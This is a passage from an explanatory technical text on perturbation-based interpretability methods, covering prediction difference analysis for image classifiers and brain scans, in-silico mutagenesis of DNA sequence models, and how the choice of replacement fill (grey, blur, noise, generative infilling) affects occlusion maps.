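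Zintgraf and colleagues used ten samples because they saw no significant difference with more. The score for one patch can be off by a third of a bit, but most pixels in the final map average over many patches. With k = 10, a pixel away from the edges lies under 100 patches, each with its own random replacements. If the patches' errors are independent, averaging reduces a typical error from 0.33 bits to about 0.03. Averaging doesn't help a corner pixel, which lies under only one patch, or any pixel when k = 1 or the patches do not overlap. Ten samples may be too few in those cases. A simple check is to run the procedure twice with different random numbers and compare the maps.

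Averaging helps less with marginal sampling in *DeepVis PredDiff*. The code replaces each patch with the patches at the same location in the first S images in its folder. It uses the same S images at every position, so the errors of neighbouring patches are correlated. If the image being explained is one of them, one replacement is the original patch, which pulls the score towards zero.

### Interpreting the scores

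A patch gets a positive score if it supports the class better than its plausible replacements do on average, a negative score if it supports the class less well, and zero if it does equally well. The score therefore depends on which replacements are plausible. A patch of dog's fur might support "dog" but will still score close to zero if every sampled replacement also looks like fur.

This is why a pixel gets a high score under conditional sampling only if it affects the class output and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In the earlier example, a neighbour with a brightness of 200 led conditional sampling to draw values around 196. Suppose the pixel's actual brightness is 198, and each unit of brightness adds 0.02 to the output. Conditional sampling then gives a score of 0.02 × (198 − 196) = 0.04. Marginal sampling draws values around 120, which gives 0.02 × (198 − 120) = 1.56. The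 network depends on the pixel equally in both cases, but conditional sampling scores it near zero because its value is easy to predict from its neighbours. If the pixel had no influence on the output, both scores would be zero, however unusual its value.

Negative scores can reveal an unexpected weakness. In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues mapped the evidence for "tabby cat" in an image that GoogLeNet classified correctly. Large parts of the face counted against the class, while an ear counted strongly for it. They suggest the face looked more like another kind of cat. Maps for other classes from the same run may identify the competing class, which a negative score alone does not.

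Gu and Tresp doubt that the negative scores are reliable. In their examples, the negative regions lay on the object itself, not on distracting objects around it, and they point out that the classifier must process many artificial images unlike its training data. The location does not prove an error, since part of an object can resemble another class, as the cockatoo's white body probably resembled a white wolf. But a replacement patch can also change the output because it looks artificial, and we cannot tell from the sign of the score which explanation is correct.

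### Units inside the network

The same average can measure how one unit affects another. Let h be the activations of a layer and z the value of any unit in a later layer. Removing h_i means averaging z over plausible values of h_i while keeping the rest of the layer fixed:

g(z | h∖i) = Σ p(h_i | h∖i) · z(h∖i, h_i).

An activation is generally not a probability, so it has no odds. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore use the activation difference, which is z with the layer intact minus the average g(z | h∖i). If h is the input image and z is a class probability, this average reduces to the original equation.

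They measured how patches of the image affected units in three layers of GoogLeNet. A feature map has many units, so they made a map for each unit and averaged these maps. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the first convolutional layer responded to simple patterns such as edges. A middle layer responded to more complex features, including parts of the cat's face, and in the last convolutional layer only a few feature maps were active. Across several photographs, one middle-layer feature responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. Averaging shows what the whole feature map responds to, but if units at different positions respond to the same patch in opposite ways, their scores can cancel out.

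### Results on photographs

Zintgraf and colleagues tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a 16-layer VGG network, all already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. With k = 10, l = 14 and S = 10, analysing one image on a graphics card took an average of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG.

They first compared marginal and conditional sampling on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone that GoogLeNet had classified correctly. Conditional sampling concentrated the maps more around the object. Marginal sampling also gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, most visibly in the saxophone picture. This is expected from the formula, and they used conditional sampling for all their other results.

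Next they varied the patch size on AlexNet, always keeping l = k + 4. Removing a single pixel (k = 1) changed the predictions measurably, which they had not expected, but the signs in these single-pixel maps were hard to interpret. Larger patches gave smoother maps and a clearer picture of the evidence for and against the class, until the maps became blurred. They settled on k = 10. Removing several pixels together can have an effect that removing them one at a time does not, so the larger-patch maps were not simply blurred versions of the single-pixel ones.

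The single-pixel maps also tended to highlight outlines. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the top 5 per cent of pixels in these maps and in gradient maps, and found that theirs concentrated on the object's edges while the gradient maps concentrated on the object itself. Conditional sampling probably contributes to this, because a pixel on a boundary is harder to predict from its neighbours than one inside a smooth surface. A bright outline therefore does not show that the network ignores the interior.

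The comparison of three kinds of elephant used AlexNet. The ears distinguished the winning class only after the softmax. The maps of the logits show activation differences, while the maps made after the softmax show the weight of evidence, so a reader can compare their patterns but not the size of their scores.

Zintgraf and colleagues also compared the three networks on the same images. For a photograph of a balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky, and they suggest its simpler design may be the reason. VGG relied heavily on the basket. Its second-ranked class was "parachute", and they suggest that it had learned to tell balloons from parachutes by the square basket. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing the basket and checking whether "parachute" overtook "balloon". In the 2016 version, they found an even more direct contrast in a picture of a penguin,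 whose head counted for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet.

### Results on brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 100 people with HIV and 70 healthy people. The scans measured fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic damage in the brain and tends to be lower in patients. Zintgraf and colleagues used only 12 slices of each scan, which contained 902,629 voxels in full. They kept 70 of the patients to balance the groups. They then trained a logistic regression, which classified 69.3 per cent of scans correctly in cross-validation, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

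For the maps, they replaced cubes 3 voxels wide and conditioned on surrounding cubes 7 voxels wide. Scans aligned to a standard brain violate the assumption that position does not matter, since the same place in every scan contains the same structure. So they also tried dividing the brain into a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 blocks and conditioning on the block, which made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

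They compared the results with a plot of the regression's weights, a common alternative in neuroscience. That plot is the same for every patient, while prediction difference analysis gives each patient a different map. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the voxel values, so removing a cube changes them by roughly the sum of w_j (x_j − the value expected from the surroundings) over its voxels, where w_j is the weight of voxel j. A voxel therefore scores highly if it has a large weight and an unexpected value in that patient.

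Zintgraf and colleagues also found that the weights were much noisier, with relevant voxels more scattered. Part of that difference must come from the averaging, since each voxel's score combines up to 27 overlapping cubes. Smoothing the weights in the same way would have made the comparison fairer. The maps for patients and healthy people showed distinct patterns, but the examples included only scans that the classifier had labelled correctly. Zintgraf and colleagues did not claim that these results were medically valid, and they did not have experts assess the maps.

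### How strong the evidence is

All these findings come from looking at the maps. Zintgraf and colleagues selected the photographs in the main text from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and they describe these photographs as quite representative. They also show 34 randomly chosen photographs next to gradient maps, which makes it less likely that they picked only the successes. But they did not measure whether removing the highest-scoring pixels changed the prediction more than removing others, or compare their maps with those produced by covering patches with a plain grey square. They prefer maps that concentrate on the object, but such maps are not necessarily more accurate, because a network can rely on the background.

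Gu and Tresp later included the method in a test on 1,000 photographs. For each one, they found the highest-scoring position in the map, covered it with a 9-by-9 patch of the average colour and measured the fall in the log-odds of the class. Prediction difference analysis did worse than their own variant, which scores patches by showing the network one patch at a time, enlarged to full size. In a photograph of a tiger, prediction difference analysis also marked the grass as relevant. They suggest that covering part of the tiger barely lowered the score because the rest of the animal was enough for the network to classify it, so the small changes from covering the background stood out.

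The test examined only one position in each image, and it favours methods whose top score falls where a small patch of uniform colour harms the prediction most. Prediction difference analysis instead estimates the effect of replacing a patch with plausible alternatives, so a low result in this test does not show that its estimates are wrong.

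## Mutating a DNA sequence letter by letter

In-silico mutagenesis (ISM) replaces the letter at every position in a DNA sequence with each of its three alternatives. Prediction difference analysis can only sample the replacements for a colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels, because there are too many to try them all. *Fundamentals for predicting transcriptional regulations from DNA sequence patterns* (Koido, Tomizuka and Terao, 2024) lists ISM as one of three common ways to study how mutations affect gene activity. The others are to compare the DNA and gene activity of many people, and to build mutated sequences and measure them in cells. ISM is the least direct of the three, but it can score a mutation that nobody has observed.

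### Scoring every variant

Mutating a letter moves the 1 in its column of the input grid to one of the other three rows and leaves every other column unchanged. A sequence of L letters therefore has 3L single-letter variants. If x is the original sequence, or reference, and x(i→b) is a copy with letter b at position i, the score of the mutation is

Δ(i, b) = f(x(i→b)) − f(x).

As in PlantDeepSEA, a negative score means that the original letter supported the output. The procedure has four steps:

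1. Run the network on the reference and store the prediction.
2. At the first position, make three copies of the reference, each with a different one of the other letters.
3. Run the network on each copy, subtract the stored prediction and enter the result in a table with four rows and L columns. The original letter gets a zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at every other position.

Suppose a network predicts how strongly a protein binds to a piece of DNA, measured in sequencing reads, and that it predicts 8 reads for the invented sequence CTGAT. Its predictions for the reference and the 15 variants are:

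| New letter | Position 1 (C) | Position 2 (T) | Position 3 (G) | Position 4 (A) | Position 5 (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| G | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| T | 9 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

Subtracting 8 from every entry gives the ISM table. The last three rows reduce each column to a single score, in three different ways:

| | Position 1 (C) | Position 2 (T) | Position 3 (G) | Position 4 (A) | Position 5 (T) |
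|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −6 | −7 | −6 | −1 |
| G | 0 | −5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| T | +1 | 0 | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| Mean of the three changes | +0.33 | −5 | −5 | −1.33 | −0.33 |
| Largest change | +1 | −6 | −7 | +8 | −1 |
| Mean-centred reference letter | −0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

The network evidently responds to the letters TGA in the middle, and the outer letters hardly matter.

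### One score per position

The mean measures the average effect of replacing the original letter. It gives positions 2 and 3 the same score, even though every mutation at position 2 is harmful and position 3 tolerates an A. At position 4 the mean is misleadingly small because a large gain partly cancels two large losses.

Scoring each position by its largest change, regardless of sign, avoids this cancellation and identifies position 4 as the most sensitive. But the sign of that change describes only one mutation. A reader might take the +8 to mean that the original A weakens binding, although A is better than C or G and worse only than T. Taking the largest of three values also tends to exaggerate the score if the predictions are noisy.

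The mean-centred score subtracts the average of all four entries in a column, including the zero, from the entry for the original letter. A positive value means the original letter gives a higher output than the average letter, so the scores have the same sign convention as an occlusion map. The score is always −3/4 times the mean of the three changes, so it adds no new information and the two rank positions identically. Centring is useful because it can be applied to the whole column. At position 4, the centred values are 1 for A, −5 for both C and G, and 9 for T, which compares the network's output for all four letters without treating the original one as special.

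Any single score discards information in the table, so the table is worth keeping, and the score is best used only to find positions to examine.

### Difference or fold change

The example measures each mutation's effect as a difference in reads. The log fold change, log₂(f(x(i→b))/f(x)), measures it as a ratio instead. Mutating A to T at position 4 doubles the prediction from 8 to 16 and scores +1. Mutating G to C at position 3 reduces it from 8 to 1 and scores −3. The gain is larger than the loss in reads (+8 against −7), but the loss is three times as large on the log scale.

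Fold changes make it easier to compare sequences with different levels of activity. A mutation that reduces a prediction from 0.8 to 0.1 scores −3, the same as one that reduces it from 8 to 1, though the difference is only −0.7. This can be a weakness, since an experiment may not be able to distinguish either 0.8 or 0.1 from zero. Adding a small constant to both predictions before dividing reduces the problem. With a constant of 1, the fall from 8 to 1 scores −2.17 and the fall from 0.8 to 0.1 only −0.71.

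The right scale depends on what the network predicts. If it predicts the logarithm of a read count, subtracting two outputs gives the log fold change, and taking another logarithm would be a mistake. If it predicts a probability, the outputs can be compared as probabilities or log-odds, as for images. For some outputs, ratios are not meaningful. In *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted bacteria into four groups by brightness and trained networks to predict a sequence's average group number, from 1 to 4. They report plain differences because a sequence with a score of 4 is brighter than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as bright.

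*XChrom* (Miao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes 1,344 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is to proteins in each of many individual cells. A full scan needs 4,032 variants, and the same variants can supply a table for every cell.

### Reading both strands

DNA has two strands. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C pairs with G. Cells read the strands in opposite directions, so the sequence CTGAT on one strand appears as its reverse complement, ATCAG, on the other. Both describe the same molecule, but a network receives them as different grids and may give different predictions.

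A common remedy is to score each mutation on both strands and average the results. Position i on one strand corresponds to position L + 1 − i on the other, and the mutated letter must be replaced by its complement. Changing A to T at position 4 of CTGAT is the same mutation as changing T to A at position 2 of ATCAG. If the first version scores +8 and the second +5, the average is +6.5. This doubles the number of forward passes. Comparing the two scores also provides a check, because they describe the same molecule and a large difference between them must come from the network.

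Averaging is simple for accessibility, which has no direction. But cells copy a gene into RNA from only one strand, so if a network predicts RNA separately for each strand, its two outputs must be swapped when the input is reversed.

Networks can also deal with the strands during training. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* (Rafi, Nogina and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition to predict gene activity in yeast, in which seven of the ten leading teams used the reverse strand in some way. The winners trained on both strands and added a row to the input grid to mark which strand the sequence came from. Anyone mutating a sequence for such a network must also set that row correctly.

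### From short binding sites to long stretches of the genome

Koido and colleagues trace machine learning on DNA sequences back to methods that counted short strings of letters and passed the counts to a simpler classifier, a support vector machine. In 2015, one of these classifiers predicted mutation effects that agreed well with several kinds of laboratory measurement.

Convolutional networks arrived in the same year. DeepBind predicts where proteins bind. Its inputs are 14 to 101 letters long, according to *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction*. Its developers displayed the effects of all single-letter changes as "mutation maps", like the table above. DeepSEA extended the input to 1,000 letters but predicts activity only in the central 200. The surrounding letters provide context, so mutating them can also change the prediction.

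In its own evaluation, DeepSEA distinguished active from inactive regions with a median AUROC of 0.958, against 0.896 for the string-counting classifier. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random active region above a random inactive one. Basset, which predicts accessibility in 164 cell types, had a mean AUROC of 0.895 against 0.780. The networks were better at recognising active regions, but these scores don't measure how well they predict the effect of a mutation within one.

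In 2018, networks began to predict gene expression, the amount of RNA that a cell makes from a gene. This requires a longer input because enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, can be far from the gene. Basenji takes 131,000 letters and predicts a read count for each block of 128 letters. Enformer, from 2021, takes about 197,000 letters and can use information up to 100,000 letters from the start of a gene, compared with 20,000 for its predecessor, Basenji2. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes about a million letters.

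Longer inputs complicate ISM in two ways. The experimenter has to choose which part of the output to record, since a mutation in an enhancer may change the prediction at the enhancer, at the start of a distant gene, or at both. A full scan also requires more variants, about 590,000 for Enformer's input and three million for AlphaGenome's. Most users therefore mutate only a region of interest. Others use software such as fastISM, which avoids repeating unchanged parts of the computation, or approximate the table of scores by compressed sensing or a Taylor expansion.

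The method also works for RNA. Before a cell uses an RNA copy of a gene, it cuts out some segments and joins the rest, a process called splicing. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (Michielsen, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on stretches of 6,144 letters to predict how often brain cells keep the segment in the middle. A mutation's score is the predicted change in that frequency.

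### Replacing a whole binding site

A protein usually recognises a site of several letters, and changing one of them may weaken the site without disabling it. To measure what the whole site contributes, an experimenter has to replace all of it at once. There are about 10^15 possible sequences of 25 letters, too many to try, so the solution is again to draw a random sample and average the results.

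*HOX paralogs selectively convert binding of ubiquitous transcription factors into tissue-specific patterns* (Bridoux, Zarrineh and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to study proteins that control the development of mouse embryos. Two related proteins, HOXA2 and HOXA3, bind similar DNA sequences but help form different parts of the face and neck. Both usually bind alongside a third protein, MEIS. Bridoux and colleagues suspected that proteins of the Forkhead family, which are more common in the tissue where HOXA3 acts, help HOXA3 and MEIS bind there.

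They trained a convolutional network on 6,795 600-letter regions to predict the binding of all three proteins in the relevant tissues. For each Forkhead site within 100 letters of a HOX site, they replaced the 25 letters containing the Forkhead site with random pairs of letters drawn from the rest of the region, ran the network, and repeated this 100 times. The score was the average change in predicted binding.

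Drawing pairs instead of single letters keeps the replacement closer to the composition of the region. In mammals, for example, a C followed by a G is much rarer than expected from the frequencies of C and G, so drawing letters one at a time would produce too many such pairs. The method is still closer to marginal than to conditional sampling, because the draw does not depend on which letters would fit next to the site.

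A random replacement can also create a new binding site by chance. The HOX site that Bridoux and colleagues looked for is TGATNNAT, where N can be any letter. In a replacement of 25 letters, the site could start at 18 places on either strand, and its six fixed letters match with a probability of 1 in 4,096 if all letters are equally common. So about 0.9 per cent of replacements, or roughly one of the 100, contain a new HOX site. That could determine the result if only one replacement were used, but it has little effect on an average of 100.

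Erasing Forkhead sites significantly lowered the predicted binding of HOXA3 and MEIS in the tissue where HOXA3 acts, but had no significant average effect on predicted HOXA2 binding in the tissue where HOXA2 acts. As a control, Bridoux and colleagues erased sites for GATA proteins, another family, and found no significant average effect on predicted HOX or MEIS binding. This makes it unlikely that replacing any 25 letters would have lowered the prediction.

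This is the genomic counterpart of prediction difference analysis, except in the order of averaging and taking logarithms. Zintgraf and colleagues average the probabilities and then take the logarithm. Bridoux and colleagues average values that are already logarithms, because their network predicts binding on a logarithmic scale. This gives more weight to replacements that nearly abolish binding.

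In cultured cells, adding a Forkhead protein to HOX, MEIS and a partner protein increased the activity of an enhancer, which gives the predictions some support. But that experiment added a protein instead of erasing its binding site, and Bridoux and colleagues point out that the loose DNA in such tests does not reproduce how proteins cooperate on the packaged DNA of a chromosome.

Replacing sites one at a time, like single-letter ISM, can miss sites that matter. If a sequence has two copies of a site and either is enough, erasing one may not change the prediction.

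### Building the altered sequence

ISM always replaces a letter with another valid letter, so a laboratory can synthesise the altered sequence, put it into a cell and measure what happens. The model's prediction can then be checked against that measurement, whereas there is no independent way to establish the correct output for a photograph partly covered by a grey square.

Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023), in *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, used this to design enhancers for fruit flies. They started with random sequences of 500 letters and a network that predicts accessibility in different cell types of the fly brain. In each round they scored all 1,500 single-letter variants and kept the mutation that most increased the prediction for Kenyon cells, a type of neuron. After 15 rounds, the typical prediction had risen from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

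They then chose 13 of the designed sequences at random and inserted each into the fly genome next to a gene for a fluorescent protein. Ten were active specifically in Kenyon cells. The flies carrying the other three also lacked a marker of those cells, so the cells may have been missing. When Taskiran and colleagues used the same random starting sequences to design enhancers for a type of glial cell, four out of six worked.

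They also mutated six working enhancers to add sites for proteins that repress gene activity, without changing any site that the network treated as activating. All six stopped working. A network that had learned to recognise only activating sites would not have predicted this.

These are strong results for the network, but they are about the largest predicted effects, and each design combined several mutations. They do not show that the hundreds of small scores in a typical ISM table are accurate.

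### Agreement with laboratory measurements

Like any perturbation score, an ISM score describes the network exactly but only predicts what happens in the cell, and that prediction can be wrong even if the network is accurate on ordinary sequences. Koido and colleagues therefore consider it essential to compare scores with laboratory measurements, and suggest using the comparison to set a threshold above which scores are reliable.

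One reason for caution is that the underlying network may predict poorly. For RNA segments whose use differs between cell types, the median rank correlation between the predictions of Michielsen and colleagues' network and the measurements was about 0.5 in glia but only 0.3 in neurons. (A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.) A mutation map for neurons would describe the network as exactly as a map for glia, but it would be weaker evidence about the cells. Still, Michielsen and colleagues report that they could accurately predict the effects of known splicing variants, so a low overall correlation does not make every score useless.

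Small changes are also harder to predict than overall activity. Rafi and colleagues gave competitors 6.7 million random sequences of 80 letters, with measurements of the gene activity each produced in yeast. The test set included 44,340 pairs of sequences that differed by one letter, and the models had to predict the difference in activity within each pair. Rafi and colleagues included these pairs because earlier work had found differences between nearly identical sequences much harder to predict, and they gave them the greatest weight in the scoring because the effects of single-letter variants matter for the genetics of complex traits. An error of 0.5 is small on a scale from 0 to 17, but it can reverse the order of two sequences with activities of 10.0 and 10.2.

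The most direct test of ISM is saturation mutagenesis, in which researchers build and measure every single-letter variant of a sequence. For human DNA, a common reference is the data Martin Kircher and colleagues published in 2019 for 20 promoters and enhancers linked to disease. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene.

Xu and colleagues made a related comparison in bacteria, using a 156-letter promoter that responds to the pollutant phenol. They measured 11,940 designed variants, trained two networks, one of them convolutional, and averaged the networks' predictions. On 1,791 variants held back from training, the averaged predictions had a rank correlation of 0.928 with the measurements.

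For ISM, they took 1,000 versions of the promoter and changed the letter at each of the 156 positions to each of the other three, making 468,000 mutations in total. They compared the predicted effects with experimental ones in two regions. The rank correlation was 0.843 over 264 possible substitutions in the region where the activating protein binds, and 0.675 over 78 in a second region, where a protein bends the DNA. Both are lower than the correlation for whole sequences.

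The experiment suggests why the second region is harder. Xu and colleagues compared the effects of the same letters in promoters with mutations in one region and promoters with mutations in both. In the first region, 82 of 94 letters affected activity in the same direction in both settings, compared with only 20 of 32 in the second. So an ISM table for one version of a promoter may not apply to another, even if every prediction in it is correct. Scanning many versions, as they did, reveals which effects depend on the rest of the sequence.

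Xu and colleagues' correlations need careful interpretation, because the experimental effects came from the same kind of data as the networks' training examples. They calculated these effects from how much more often each letter occurred among the brightest bacteria than among the dimmest. This pools sequences that differ at other positions too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single mutation. The agreement shows that the networks had learned the patterns in this collection of promoters, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a different promoter.

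In a smaller test with new measurements, Xu and colleagues built 24 promoters individually and found a rank correlation of 0.797 between predicted and measured activity. Without the four promoters that barely worked, the correlation was 0.650, so the networks were better at identifying broken promoters than at ranking functional ones. Six of the 24 were edited versions of others in the set. All three edits meant to reduce activity did so. Of the three meant to increase it, one raised activity by 47 per cent, one had almost no effect and one reduced it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the predictions can help choose which sequences to test but cannot replace testing.

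### Differences between people

The most serious failure is predicting the wrong direction of an effect. People's genomes differ at many positions, and a network that correctly modelled how mutations affect a gene should be able to predict who has higher expression of it. *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that existing networks could not do this for most genes. For some genes, predicted and measured expression had a strong negative correlation, meaning that the network consistently predicted higher expression for the people who had lower expression.

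A strong negative correlation suggests that the network has learned something. If one mutation accounts for most of the differences in a gene's expression, a network that predicts little effect for it will have a correlation near zero, while one that predicts a large effect with the wrong sign will have a correlation near −1. Averaging over many genes can hide both kinds of error, since positive and negative correlations cancel.

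The training data may explain this. Networks such as Enformer learn from the reference genome, a single standard sequence, so their training data include thousands of different regions but never two versions of the same region. To test whether examples of such differences would help, Rastogi and colleagues continued Enformer's training (fine-tuning) on the genomes and gene expression of people from a group of 421. Their best version predicted the difference in expression between two people rather than each person's expression separately, which forces the network to attribute that difference to the few letters that differ between them.

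These are the average correlations between predicted and measured expression across people who were not in the training data:

| Test | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Original Enformer, genes later used in fine-tuning | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on one person at a time, same genes | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of people, same genes | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of Europeans, tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria | 0.17 |

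The last row uses a separate group of genes. The improvement is substantial, but on the first group of genes, simple linear models that add up the effects of known variants did about as well as the best fine-tuned network. On 670 genes left out of the fine-tuning, the network was no better than the original Enformer, or slightly worse, and many of these genes still had negative correlations. Adding laboratory measurements of more than 200,000 variants to the training did not help either.

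Rastogi and colleagues found a likely reason by keeping parts of the network fixed during fine-tuning. Fixing both the convolutional layers and the later layers that combine information from distant parts of the sequence made little difference, so most of the improvement came from adjusting the last two layers. The network had apparently learned the effects of particular variants in particular genes rather than better general rules for reading DNA.

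The original Enformer could still distinguish variants that probably cause differences in expression from those that probably do not. It did this better than several of the linear models, although its training data included no examples of the variants. Rastogi and colleagues infer that it can often find the important variants but predicts the size or direction of their effects incorrectly. When they compared the original and fine-tuned networks on unseen genes, the correlations were also more similar in strength than in sign. For human gene expression, a large ISM score is therefore more useful for choosing which mutations to test than for predicting whether they raise or lower the gene's activity.

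## Choosing what replaces the removed part

Covering part of an image with a grey square gives the network an input unlike any in its training data, whereas changing a DNA letter does not. The square adds four straight edges, a flat surface and a shape, so the change in output combines the effect of these features with the effect of hiding the region.

Let f(x without S) be the output the network would give if it had no information about S. A convolutional network has no such output, but the idea lets us split the score in two:

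f(x) − f(x with S grey) = [f(x) − f(x without S)] + [f(x without S) − f(x with S grey)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the information in S, and the second is the effect of the grey square. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.90, would be 0.85 without the information in a patch of lawn, and is 0.70 with a grey square over that patch. The map gives the patch a score of 0.20, of which 0.15 comes from the square.

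The response to the replacement itself can be large. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, slid a grey patch of 53 by 53 pixels over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the patch lay entirely outside the object's bounding box, the class probability still changed by 0.09 on average. When a generative model filled the same patch with generated scenery, the average change was only 0.04. Backgrounds carry some evidence about the class, so the change of 0.04 is not necessarily an error, but much of the 0.05 difference between the two fills is probably a response to the grey. In a photograph of a freight car, hiding part of the car with a grey square reduced the probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out irregular pieces of the background reduced it to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

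### Constant colours, noise and blur

A constant colour takes the least computation of any replacement, and anyone can reproduce it exactly. Experimenters often choose black because an input of zero adds nothing to a weighted sum. But Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that black is still not neutral when it covers only part of an image, or when the network adds constants to its sums. A constant colour also cannot remove anything that already has that colour. A black patch over a black nose changes nothing, so the nose scores zero however much the network relies on it. The dataset's average colour is less extreme, so it usually contrasts less with the surroundings, but it still produces a flat square.

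Grün and colleagues recommend filling the patch with random pixel values, because convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges and a patch of one colour may affect the output in unpredictable ways. However, noise also has sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, compared a constant colour, noise and a blurred copy of the image. They used gradient descent, rather than a sliding square, to find the smallest mask that would make the class score collapse. In one photograph, a search with a constant colour left the object, a pole, in place and drew sharp marks in the sky that lowered the score. They found that constant colours and noise cause such artefacts more easily than blur does. Making the masks smooth and shifting them slightly at random reduced the problem. A sliding square is not optimised to lower the score,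 so it should cause these artefacts less often, though it can still do so by accident.

Blurring produces softer edges, but it doesn't remove all the information. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs at the strength Fong and Vedaldi used, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes. Blurring also barely changes a smooth region such as a clear sky, so the region scores close to zero whether or not the network uses it.

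Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well each replacement hides an object. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outline in four ways and recorded how often a classifier still named the right species:

| What fills the outline | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Scenery from a generative model | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

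The classifier recognised more of the images in which grey replaced the bird than those in which generated scenery did, perhaps because the grey area kept the bird's outline. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that the generative model removes the bird more effectively than grey or blur. But accuracy was lowest with noise, which shows a weakness of the test. A classifier can fail because the bird is gone or because the replacement looks like something else, and accuracy does not distinguish between these causes.

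### Real patches and generated ones

A patch from another photograph has natural texture, but it rarely matches its surroundings, so its borders are visible. It may also bring in part of another object. Averaging over several patches reduces the influence of each one, but they all have borders. The local normal distribution that Zintgraf and colleagues used matches the colours at the border better, but *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* describes a normal distribution as a poor model of natural images.

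Generative infilling uses a neural network trained to complete pictures with missing regions, based on the whole visible image rather than just a narrow frame. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) compared two such networks with four simpler replacements. For each photograph, they searched for a small set of pixels that preserved the classification when the replacement filled the rest. They scored the maps in two ways on 50,000 photographs.

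The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels fails to match the box that people drew around the object. The saliency metric is computed by cropping the photograph to the highlighted box, enlarging the crop and running the classifier on it. It equals the logarithm of the box's share of the image minus the logarithm of the class probability, so it is low when the box is small and the class probability is still high. Lower values are better on both measures.

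| Replacement | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a generative network) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual attention GAN (a generative network) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The contextual attention GAN produced the sharpest and most realistic fills. It was the best of the six on the saliency metric and the worst on localisation. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps highlight small regions that are enough for the classifier, while people draw boxes around whole objects. That seems right, because localisation is a weak test here. Only one of the six replacements did better than a box placed in the centre of every photograph, which had an error of 46.9 per cent.

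Agarwal and Nguyen compared fills for occlusion maps more directly. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 photographs of places, they kept the sliding patch at 29 pixels with a stride of 3 and changed only what filled it. To score a map, they set pixels to zero in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. A lower value means the probability fell sooner.

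| Map | ImageNet | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Sliding patch, grey | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Sliding patch, generated scenery | 0.177 | 0.194 |

By this measure, the grey patch was barely better than random scores for objects and worse than random for places. Infilling improved both results slightly. It also made the maps more consistent across patch sizes on two of three similarity measures. It reduced localisation error from 41.9 to 39.0 per cent, but drawing the box around the entire photograph does about as well. The generative model takes about 0.2 seconds on a graphics card for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, so filling all 4,356 patch positions for one map would take nearly 15 minutes.

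An infilling model can also put back what the experimenter meant to remove. When the patch covered part of the freight car, the model completed the car. This restored most of the evidence, so the score was low, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network did not use that part of the car.

The generative model can also introduce errors. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid the background of bird photographs, the model put feathers and beaks in the scenery. They attribute this to its training, which had not prepared it to generate a background from the object alone. Chang and colleagues' search required the same task, and they acknowledge that their explanations can be only as good as the generative model. Both teams used the same model, released in 2018, so their results are not independent evidence about infilling in general. A better generator, such as a recent diffusion model, should make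 fewer of these errors, but it should also be better at redrawing a hidden face.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use "missingness bias" for the distortion that comes from imitating a missing region. To measure it, they tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 26 million parameters, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs while blacking out more and more patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed the patches in random order, from most to least relevant to the classification, or from least to most relevant.

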